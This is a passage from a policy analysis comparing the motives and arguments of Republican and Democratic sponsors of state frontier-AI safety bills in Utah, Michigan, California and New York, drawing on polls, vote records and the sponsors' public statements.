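This explanation fits Fiefia better than it fits any other supporter. He worked in technology sales at Google and the software company Workday before entering the Utah House in January 2025. He told Beal-Cvetko that the public was "always the product" and that he left Google after growing uneasy about how much personal information it held and how it used it.

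By April 2026 he was describing his time at Google in terms of AI. AP reported that he had managed a team working with companies on an early Google AI model, and that he came away thinking "Big Tech cares about their bottom line". Both accounts can be true, but his emphasis moved from data to AI as his legislation did. PYMNTS's *Failed Utah AI Bill Highlights Ongoing Conflict Between States and Feds* (2026) calls him a former Google executive, which overstates his role as a sales manager. The job showed him the company's commercial incentives but did not make him an expert on dangerous capabilities.

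His first major bill, HB 418 of 2025, came from the same distrust. It requires social media companies to let users take their data, including their network of contacts, to rival services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia, who calls himself pro-business, defended the bill on property grounds, arguing that users had created what the companies were selling. He said conservatives who disliked regulation had concluded that the companies had "crossed the line". McKell, the Senate sponsor of HB 286, had also sponsored a social media law, Utah's 2023 restrictions on minors' accounts.

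HB 418 passed almost unanimously, while HB 286 never reached a final vote. Distrust of large technology companies was so common in the Utah legislature that it cannot explain why Fiefia wrote a frontier bill and Cullimore resisted it.

A desire to rein in technology companies explains even less of the support in California. Mathis voted against the bill on deceptive election content on the same day that he supported SB 1047. Dixon, Sanchez and Johnson voted for SB 53 but against a bill to restrict shared pricing algorithms. Legislators with that motive would have had good reason to support the election and pricing bills too.

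### Child safety

Child safety could explain support for the bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee, whose sponsors emphasized it, but not for the California and New York bills or Lightner's, which contained no provisions on children.

Fiefia's concern evidently predated HB 286. In May 2025 he blamed children's poor mental health on a slow, reactive approach to social media and feared that lawmakers would repeat the mistake with AI. He later told Deseret News that he had met several parents whose children had formed "deep attachments" to chatbots, and one whose child had been talked through suicide by a chatbot.

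The timing of the child safety provisions suggests a tactical motive as well. Trump's executive order of December 2025 exempted child safety laws from its request that Congress override state AI rules. Lightner introduced her bill before the order and included no child protection plan, while three of the four Republican bills introduced after the order had one. The exemption gave sponsors who expected federal opposition a good reason to add child safety provisions, and Storer cited it in defense of her Nebraska bill. However, lawsuits over chatbots and teenage suicides also drew more attention in those months, so the timing alone does not show whether sponsors acted out of sincere concern or for tactical advantage.

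### State authority

SB 1047 passed in August 2024, before Trump returned to office and before Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws. The Republicans who voted for it were therefore probably not trying to defend the states against the federal government.

Support for state authority over AI is a more plausible motive for Fiefia. In May 2025 he argued that states could adapt to new technology faster than Congress. In June 2026 he and 202 other state legislators signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze on state AI laws proposed in the Great American AI Act, a draft US House bill, according to Broadband Breakfast.

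Many more Republicans opposed federal limits on state AI laws than supported frontier AI bills. The US Senate voted 99–1 to strip the moratorium from Trump's budget bill, PYMNTS notes, and Cullimore signed Fiefia's letter against the moratorium without supporting HB 286. Belief in state authority gave Fiefia a reason to resist the White House once it opposed his bill, but it does not explain why he chose to legislate on frontier AI.

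### Advocacy groups and draft text

Similar text and arguments appear in different states, whatever the sponsor's party, which is consistent with advocates supplying the bills. The California Senate Rules Committee (2025) lists three outside groups as "sources", or sponsors, of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, the Secure AI Project and Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy. At least one of the three also worked on the bills in Michigan and Utah.

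The Secure AI Project's role is clearest in Utah. TechBuzz News (2026) reports that it "helped shape the legislation", and HB 286's duties on catastrophic risk closely follow those in SB 53. The bill's launch announcement, published by Utah Policy, credits "extensive input from AI experts and child safety groups". It quotes both the Secure AI Project and Encode and ends with a description of each, as press releases usually do for the organizations that issue them.

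The evidence in Michigan is less direct. Doris testified for the Secure AI Project, but accounts of the hearing do not mention anyone from Encode or identify who drafted HB 4668. New York's RAISE Act is a possible model, since it had already passed when Lightner introduced her bill in June 2025 and used similar thresholds for deaths and damage. She cannot have copied the safety plan requirement from SB 53, because Wiener did not add that requirement until July.

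Similar wording also suggests that the Secure AI Project contributed to Lightner's bill. According to MichiganVotes, the bill would require developers "to implement safety and security protocols to manage critical risks". Utah Policy's announcement uses almost the same words to describe what voters supported in a poll that the Secure AI Project and Encode commissioned. HB 286 itself uses different terms, "public safety plan" and "catastrophic risk". However, "safety and security protocol" was already a stock phrase by then.

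The groups also argued in all three states that the bills required little beyond what large companies already did voluntarily. Their coalition made this argument to California legislators about SB 53, Doris made it in Michigan, and it appeared in the Utah announcement.

Fiefia also got ideas from an AI task force at Future Caucus, a network of younger state legislators. He co-chairs the task force with Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat, and Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, is a member. AP reports that the group shares proposals through video calls and group chats. When Future Caucus announced the task force in 2025, Fiefia said, "We can't afford to let AI policy be divided by party", according to News From The States.

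The advocates' involvement can explain why the bills resemble each other, but not why particular Republicans took them up. Fiefia was regulating technology companies and worrying about AI before HB 286 existed. Lightner has no comparable public record on AI from before June 2025, so it is more plausible that advocates persuaded her to take up her bill. However, nobody has reported who approached whom.

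### What the Utah polls measured

Supporters of HB 286 also argued that voters wanted it. Public Opinion Strategies polled Utah voters for the Secure AI Project and Encode in January 2026, and two other polls asked Utah voters about AI that winter. The Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll* (2026) describes one, which was part of a national survey. *Utah & AI* (Monson 2026) reports the other, by the Sutherland Institute, a Utah think tank.

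| | Public Opinion Strategies | Institute for Family Studies | Sutherland Institute and Y2 Analytics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned by | Secure AI Project and Encode | The institute itself | Sutherland Institute |
| Date | January 2026 | December 2025 | January 27 to February 9, 2026 |
| Utah sample | Not given in the announcement or news reports | More than 500 voters | 1,147 voters |
| Subject of question | Requiring protocols "to manage critical risks and protect children" | The right of states to regulate AI | How much to regulate AI in different areas; who should keep children safe |
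| Main result | 90% in favor, 76% strongly | Majorities in both parties in favor | 73% to 87% for some regulation in every area except family life; government ranked last for child safety |
| By party | Not given | Republicans 63%, Democrats 68% | Republicans likelier to choose parents and schools |

The most widely quoted figure, 90%, is the least informative about Republican support. According to Utah Policy's summary, the question combined critical risks with protecting children, so a respondent who cared only about children could still say yes. The summary mentions no cost or counterargument. Deseret News reported that the poll also found more than 90% support for each component of HB 286, and that 61% of voters opposed Trump's executive order.

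The Institute for Family Studies gives results by party, but it asked who may regulate AI and did not mention safety plans. The poll had about 500 respondents, so the five-point gap between the parties could easily be due to chance. The institute also found majority support for penalizing AI companies over catastrophic harms and harms to children. It concluded that HB 286 would be popular, but penalizing companies after a disaster is a different policy from requiring safety plans beforehand.

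Monson's results give mixed support to the bill's child safety half. Utah voters said parents were mainly responsible for protecting children from AI, followed by technology companies and schools. But they still favored regulation in general, and a law that makes companies publish their own plans is roughly the kind of light guideline Monson recommends.

Fiefia was already calling for AI regulation in May 2025, so none of these polls can have given him the idea. They could have reassured him that a bill would be safe with Republican voters, and they gave him evidence to show hesitant colleagues.

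### Votes that cost little

The sceptical reading is that most Republican yes votes are almost no evidence of what the legislators wanted. If so, support should be highest when a bill is mild or certain to pass, and should shrink when voting yes would hurt them politically.

The California Senate's votes on SB 53 fit that pattern. The Rules Committee's list of votes shows that all ten Republicans voted for the bill in May 2025, including Grove, who had opposed SB 1047. Once the bill required safety plans, the Senate voted 29–8 for it. The New York Senate's near-unanimous vote for the RAISE Act also seems to have required little of members, particularly if clerks counted silent members as voting yes.

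Legislators who are leaving office also risk less by voting for a bill, because they no longer have to worry about a primary challenger or displeasing party leaders. Both Republicans who voted for SB 1047 in the Assembly were about to leave. Mathis was not running again, and Waldron had reached the state's 12-year limit on legislative service. Wilk, in the Senate, had also reached that limit.

Leaving office does not fully explain the yes votes, however. Jim Patterson was also leaving the Assembly but voted no, while Ochoa Bogh voted yes and stayed in the Senate. Departing members may also have felt freer to vote on conviction.

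In California, quietly abstaining was easier than voting yes, and nine Assembly Republicans did so on SB 53. The four who voted yes therefore probably had at least a mild preference for the bill.

### Dixon and Sanchez

Two of those four, Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez, had voted against SB 1047 a year earlier. They probably switched because SB 53 was narrower. Some Democrats made the same switch, which supports this explanation.

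Dixon and Sanchez do not seem to have been following business groups when they voted for the bill. Although Wiener had cut the bill back, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet were still on the Rules Committee's list of opponents on September 9, 2025, four days after the last amendments. The supporters included the California Democratic Party and the state's labor federation, which Republicans seldom follow.

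Some AI companies had softened their positions, which may have made it easier for Republicans to support the bills without appearing to attack the whole industry. Model Republic notes that by the time Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic had endorsed it and Meta had called it a "positive step".

The narrower text explains why the Republicans who had opposed SB 1047 moved toward support as a group, but not why Dixon and Sanchez moved further than their colleagues. Hoover and Wallis had also opposed SB 1047, saw the same changes and voted no again. Four other Republican opponents only went as far as abstaining.

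Dixon and Sanchez may also have voted after the outcome was clear. The Rules Committee lists the Assembly vote as 45–7, while the Assembly's journal lists it as 59–7. Members can add their votes after the result is announced if this does not change the outcome, so 14 members probably added their yes votes late. If Dixon and Sanchez were among them, they took even less political risk than it appears.

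### Fiefia under pressure

Supporting HB 286 became harder for Fiefia when the White House asked him to drop it. A legislator who had introduced the bill only as a favor to advocates, or because it seemed uncontroversial, would have had good reason to agree. Fiefia answered politely but did not withdraw it. "Transparency, accountability, and clear guardrails must be foundational to any responsible AI policy," he said in a statement to Axios.

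He then made AI a main theme of his state Senate campaign. He told Republican activists that it was "going to be our biggest fight", AP reported. A week before the primary, he signed the letter against the federal freeze. He beat McCay by 69.5% to 30.5% in the final count, according to Broadband Breakfast. Afterwards he said that "the chamber may change, but the issues and my focus won't", according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

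This is much stronger evidence of commitment than a yes vote, but it does not rule out ambition. The polls suggested that regulating AI was popular, and the dispute brought national attention to a first-term legislator. Defying the White House may have helped him on balance, but he could not have counted on that in February, when he was challenging a sitting senator and needed Republican leaders to revive his bill.

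Fiefia's persistence doesn't show which part of HB 286 mattered most to him. Distrust of technology companies, concern for children or belief in states' rights would each have led him to stand firm. If Axios's source was right that the White House offered no changes, Fiefia never had to choose between the two halves of the bill, whereas Zachary and Yager apparently had to make such a choice in Tennessee.

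Fiefia's sponsorship is also the best evidence against the sceptical reading, which explains yes votes but not why a legislator would sponsor a bill. Advocates can supply text, but the sponsor has to present the bill, negotiate over it and answer for it in public. Sponsors also risk being targeted by political committees. Leading the Future, a committee backed by technology executives and investors, has raised over $100 million, and AP reported that a pro-AI committee had spent $2.3 million against Bores by April 2026. Bores lost his congressional primary in June, although Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, argued that the attacks had raised his profile.

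Republican state politicians now have to take AI money into account. According to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026), Leading the Future spent $800,000 supporting Kansas Senate president Ty Masterson, who won the Republican nomination for governor. Fiefia campaigned openly against AI money. Deseret News traced $1.3 million to two AI-funded committees in Utah, but that money went to congressional primaries. News accounts do not link any Republican sponsor's support for these bills to donations.

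Lightner took on less risk than Fiefia. She chairs the committee that first heard her bill, so getting a hearing was easy. No one has reported that the White House pressed her to drop the bill, and she has not had to defend it in a floor debate. Writing it still took more commitment than voting yes, but it is not yet clear how much she would give up for it.

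## How Republican and Democratic sponsors argued for similar bills

Lightner's and Fiefia's bills have the same core as the laws that the Democrats Wiener, Gounardes and Bores sponsored. All four make the largest AI developers publish a safety plan and follow it. Six other provisions differ (the RAISE Act column uses the 2026 text):

| | SB 53 (Democratic) | RAISE Act (Democratic) | HB 4668 (Republican) | HB 286 (Republican) |
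|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child protection plan | No | No | No | Yes |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | No | No | No |
| Dedicated state office | No; existing emergency office | Yes; new office | No; attorney general | No; existing AI office |
| Outside audits | No | No | Yearly | No |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
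| Companion criminal bill | No | No | HB 4667 | No |

### Which provisions fit party lines

The computing cluster and the new office fit Democrats' usual support for public investment and permanent regulators, and the criminal bill fits Republicans' usual support for tougher criminal penalties.

SB 53 creates a 14-member consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, if the legislature provides the money. Three seats go to labor organizations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The RAISE Act has no similar provision, but New York separately supports Empire AI, a research computing consortium. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that a 2025 budget bill provided $90 million for it. Neither Republican bill would spend public money on AI research.

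New York's new office has more power than Utah's existing AI office would have had. It can write regulations that require further reports. It can also fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a statement identifying the company and its main owners, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. The Utah office would mainly have collected reports and recommended changes to the law.

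Lightner's felony bill may reflect her job as much as her party, since she chairs the House committee that handles criminal law.

The fines do not follow party lines at all. California's match Michigan's, and New York's match Utah's.

Only one of the four bills requires audits, and contrary to the usual pattern, its sponsor, Lightner, is a Republican. Both Democratic bills once required them too, although SB 53 would have delayed them until 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Fiefia also gave up a mandatory audit. Lightner's bill may have kept its audits only because it never reached the stage at which the other sponsors traded theirs away.

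Party explains little of the difference between these bills. HB 4668, by the Michigan Republican Lightner, contains more of what Bores, a Democrat, originally asked for than his own RAISE Act does. When Bores introduced the act, he wrote in a memo that AI labs needed to do four things: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. According to MultiState, only the plan and the incident reports remain in the final law. Lightner's bill has the plan, the outside review and the whistleblower protection, though it lets each developer decide which incidents to report.

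Democrats in Illinois also proposed a child protection plan that year, although the table makes it look like a Republican provision and Fiefia told his committee that other states did not require one. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705* describes a bill that would require frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish a "public safety and child protection plan". Its sponsor, Daniel Didech, is a Democrat, according to the radio station Cities 92.9. New York legislators had addressed part of the problem in a separate law of May 2025, which requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of self-harm.

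### The harm named first

When the California Assembly passed SB 1047 in August 2024, Senator Scott Wiener's office issued *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, which listed cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as the first danger, followed by chemical, nuclear and biological weapons and then automated crime. A year later, Wiener's statement for the official analysis of SB 53 opened with California's lead in AI innovation and named no particular disaster.

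In *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes (2025) began by asking, "Would you let your child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags?" He then asked why a parent would let the child use "an incredibly powerful AI without basic safeguards". Biological weapons and loss of control appear only in the background notes below his statement.

Gounardes's comparison to cars treats an AI model as a consumer product whose maker should build in protection before selling it. It fit his RAISE Act better in June 2025 than it does now, because the bill then still had a release ban, similar to a ban on selling unsafe cars. Even then, developers would have written their own safety plans, whereas carmakers must meet government standards. The bill also covered only large-scale disasters, not a chatbot harming one child, so Fiefia's child protection plan fits the comparison more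 closely.

Seven weeks later, Gounardes cited a different harm in arguing for the same bill. He and Bores responded to a warning from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant". Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*, put "AI-Generated Bioweapons" in the headline and said it was time to regulate "to prevent catastrophe".

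Fiefia also varied his emphasis. Cabrera (2026) reports in *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children* that he opened his committee testimony with Adam Raine's suicide and said that "a teenager paid the price" for OpenAI's haste. The written announcement on Utah Policy starts more broadly, with "the most severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence", then turns to children and public safety.

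Lightner used the example of the scammed grandmother about two weeks after Gounardes asked about the child in the car. Both had sponsored bills about mass harm, but in these examples they described a family member whom listeners could easily picture. Lightner, however, was speaking about her criminal bill.

### Who is to blame and who needs protection

Lightner blamed the criminal and wanted prosecutors to be able to "hold the perpetrator fully accountable", according to Nichols. She wanted to protect vulnerable residents. HB 4668 is based on the idea that developers share responsibility for what others do with their models, but she did not accuse developers of anything in the remarks that reporters quoted.

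Fiefia blamed a company and the competition that rushed it. He mainly wanted to protect children, but he also asked companies to "tell us how you're going to keep the public safe".

The two New York Democrats criticized technology companies most harshly. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Gounardes said that "Big tech oligarchs think it's fine to put their profits ahead of our safety". Bores said that "we should be in charge of the future, not a handful of AI giants", according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). In July they had accused technology companies and venture capitalists of paying for a "disinformation campaign" against the bill.

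Fiefia described a bad decision about one product, while Bores objected more broadly to a few companies having so much power over everyone else. The Utah bill's defenders made that argument too. Haskins, of the Heartland Institute, warned in the Washington Examiner against assuming that "concentrated private power leads to more freedom". But he made the conservative complaint that social media companies had suppressed dissent and might now do the same through AI, whereas Bores and Gounardes complained about profits and lobbying.

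Wiener was milder than his New York colleagues. In an August 2024 press release, he thanked leaders "from across industry, academia, and civil society" for their support. His ally Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the groups behind SB 1047, was more critical, saying in the same release that it was time to hold Big Tech accountable for its "unchecked power". Wiener spoke of protecting the public interest and did not single out any group as victims.

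### The role of experts

The Democrats relied heavily on scientific authority. Wiener's office pointed out that SB 1047 had the support of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whom it called the two most cited AI researchers of all time. For SB 53, it cited Newsom's working group, whose leaders included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, but acknowledged that the group's report did not endorse any specific bill. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a release from Wiener's office, also quotes the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said the law placed fewer requirements on AI companies "than we do on sandwich shops", a product safety comparison much like Gounardes's.

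Gounardes and Bores cited the International AI Safety Report, the work of an expert panel from 30 countries. They also cited the industry's own warnings to argue against its lobbying. "Altman and other AI leaders are making the case for us," they said in July.

Lightner let experts make most of the case for HB 4668, and they used some of the same evidence as Democrats. Gounardes's June release cites OpenAI's finding that its latest model was "on the cusp" of helping novices reproduce a known biological threat. Less than two weeks later, according to a paraphrase in MIRS's *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI*, experts told Lightner's committee that AI was "on the cusp" of doing the same.

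Fiefia relied less on scientists. He credited unnamed AI experts in his announcement, but the person beside him at the hearing was an actor, and his own authority came partly from having worked at Google. A parent's loss or a former employee's account of the company may persuade a committee more than a scientist's forecast, but such testimony is weaker evidence for the half of HB 286 about weapons and cyberattacks.

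### Innovation

Wiener's central claim was that "Innovation and safety can go hand in hand". He argued that turning the largest companies' voluntary promises into law would create what his office called a "level playing field". Doris made much the same point in Michigan about careless competitors. Wiener also argued that disclosure would build the public trust needed for people to use the technology widely, and that CalCompute would give startups and researchers computing power they could not afford themselves.

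Newsom adopted the same argument when he signed SB 53. The Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) says the law will help the state "both boost innovation and protect public safety". Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier, so Wiener had a practical reason to stress this argument.

The argument about a level playing field is the most convincing, at least as it applies to the few large developers that the full duties cover. The claim about trust is plausible, but Wiener's releases support it with endorsements, not evidence that customers use AI more when companies publish safety plans. CalCompute could help smaller firms, but that benefit comes from public spending and would not require safety rules.

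Gounardes and Bores similarly called SB 53 "pro-safety and pro-innovation" in September 2025, according to the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025).

Wiener argued that regulation could help the industry. Fiefia made the weaker claim that his bill would not interfere with it, telling the committee that HB 286 "doesn't stifle innovation" because it did not touch development. His claim is easier to defend in principle, but HB 286 would have affected companies' conduct before release.

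Lightner's quoted remarks do not mention innovation. Kroth, who testified for HB 4668, told Lightner's committee that AI could strengthen Michigan's farms and factories. The Mackinac Center's *AI bills in Michigan House follow heavy-handed and punitive regulatory approach* still criticized Lightner's bills for ignoring innovation. It also compared them to President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump had repealed.

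Haskins distinguished HB 286 from "left-wing AI regulation" and from rules in Europe and Democratic states, where he thought safety was often a pretext for policing speech. HB 286 borrowed so much from SB 53 that a Republican sponsor had to persuade fellow conservatives it was not a Democratic idea, a problem Wiener did not have in Sacramento.

### The relation to Washington

Gounardes and Bores treated federal inaction as an opportunity, saying in September 2025 that "in the absence of federal leadership", California and New York could create a "de facto national standard". Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) notes that Hochul signed their bill about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws. Defying a Republican president carried little political risk at home for a New York Democrat.

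Fiefia was in a harder position because he faced a White House of his own party. At first he stressed his agreement with it, and he never proposed that Utah set rules for the whole country. Lightner left the question to Doris.

The sponsors' party explains these arguments better than it explains any others, but only when combined with who was president. Wiener's August 2024 release, issued while Biden was president, describes SB 1047 as "first-in-the-nation" and does not criticize the federal government.

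The bills differ less in their treatment of federal rules than the sponsors' speeches do. SB 53, the RAISE Act and HB 286 all let a state office accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. OpenAI said it was "really pleased" with that kind of provision, according to Model Republic. Lightner's bill, HB 4668, has no similar provision, so it makes less allowance for future federal rules than the Democrats' laws do.

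### What all of them say

All five sponsors argued that the law had fallen behind AI. Lightner saw the gap in criminal law. Fiefia told Deseret News that AI was "already shaping kids' lives and the rules just haven't caught up". The Democrats pointed out that no law required companies to keep their safety promises, and Bores said the RAISE Act would "begin setting the rules of the road".

Four of the five also described their bills as modest because companies had already agreed to do much of what the bills required. Wiener called SB 1047 a "light touch, commonsense measure" and Gounardes called the RAISE Act a "reasonable, commonsense safeguard". Fiefia said that companies had already committed to safety protocols and that Utah was asking them to publish them. Lightner did not make this argument, but Doris made it for her bill.

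Some companies already do these things, but the legislative findings in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* justify a law on the grounds that "not all developers" provide consistent and sufficient information. Gounardes added that a legal duty would remove the incentive to cut corners. Fiefia said something similar about the competition behind Raine's death.

### Does party explain the difference?

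One might expect Republicans to talk about children and Big Tech and Democrats to talk about catastrophe. The sponsors' statements fit that expectation only partly:

| Sponsor | Children | Blames technology companies | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightner (R) | No | No | No, but her witnesses did |
| Fiefia (R) | Yes | Yes | Briefly, in his announcement |
| Wiener (D) | No | No, but an ally did | Yes, through his office |
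| Gounardes (D) | Yes, in a comparison | Yes | Yes |
| Bores (D) | No | Yes | Yes |

Fiefia and Wiener match the expectation best. Lightner matches neither half of it, and Gounardes used all three themes. Supporters of the Democratic bills also talked about children. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quotes a letter in which more than 20 technology and youth safety groups told Newsom that if rules like SB 53's had existed when social media began, "our children could be living in a safer, healthier world". SB 53 contains no provision specifically for children. Mathis, a Republican, defended SB 1047 by warning about attacks on the power grid.

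The year explains sponsors' attention to children better than party does. None of the three 2025 bills, from either party, had a child protection plan. In 2026, after the chatbot lawsuits and Trump's executive order, both Fiefia and Didech proposed one. But the year doesn't explain the difference between Lightner and Gounardes, who spoke in the same month.

The bills' contents explain much of the remaining difference in how sponsors argued. Wiener's bills were about large-scale harm, so he had little reason to discuss children. Fiefia talked mostly about HB 286's chapter on chatbots. Lightner described a scam because she was presenting a bill about crime. Gounardes's mention of a child in a car is the clearest exception, because nothing in the RAISE Act was specifically about children.

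Gounardes went from addressing parents in June 2025 to answering Altman's warning in July, while his party and bill stayed the same, which shows how much the occasion matters. The Democrats' statements come mostly from press releases, which have room for endorsements and scientific background. Most of Lightner's and Fiefia's come from committee hearings, where a sponsor has a few minutes to hold the members' attention. Some of the apparent difference between Republicans and Democrats may therefore come from comparing written arguments with spoken ones.

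The influence of a sponsor's party is hard to separate from that of the party controlling the chamber. Wiener, Gounardes and Bores all worked in chambers with Democratic majorities, while Lightner and Fiefia needed Republican votes first. Fiefia may have emphasized children because he was a Republican or because he had to persuade Republicans, and his statements cannot show which. Mathis, a Republican in a Democratic chamber, talked about infrastructure, but he was speaking for a Democrat's bill about large-scale harm, so the bill's contents could explain his choice as well as the chamber's majority could.

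The comparison rests on only two Republicans and three Democrats. Gounardes and Bores issued several of their statements jointly, so they are not independent cases, and Lightner's quoted remarks come from a single hearing. Among these two Republicans, only Fiefia mentioned children and Big Tech. Zachary in Tennessee and Storer in Nebraska also emphasized children, which makes that emphasis look more typical of Republicans. However, both sponsored 2026 bills that included child safety provisions, so they may have focused on children because of the year or the bill rather than their party.
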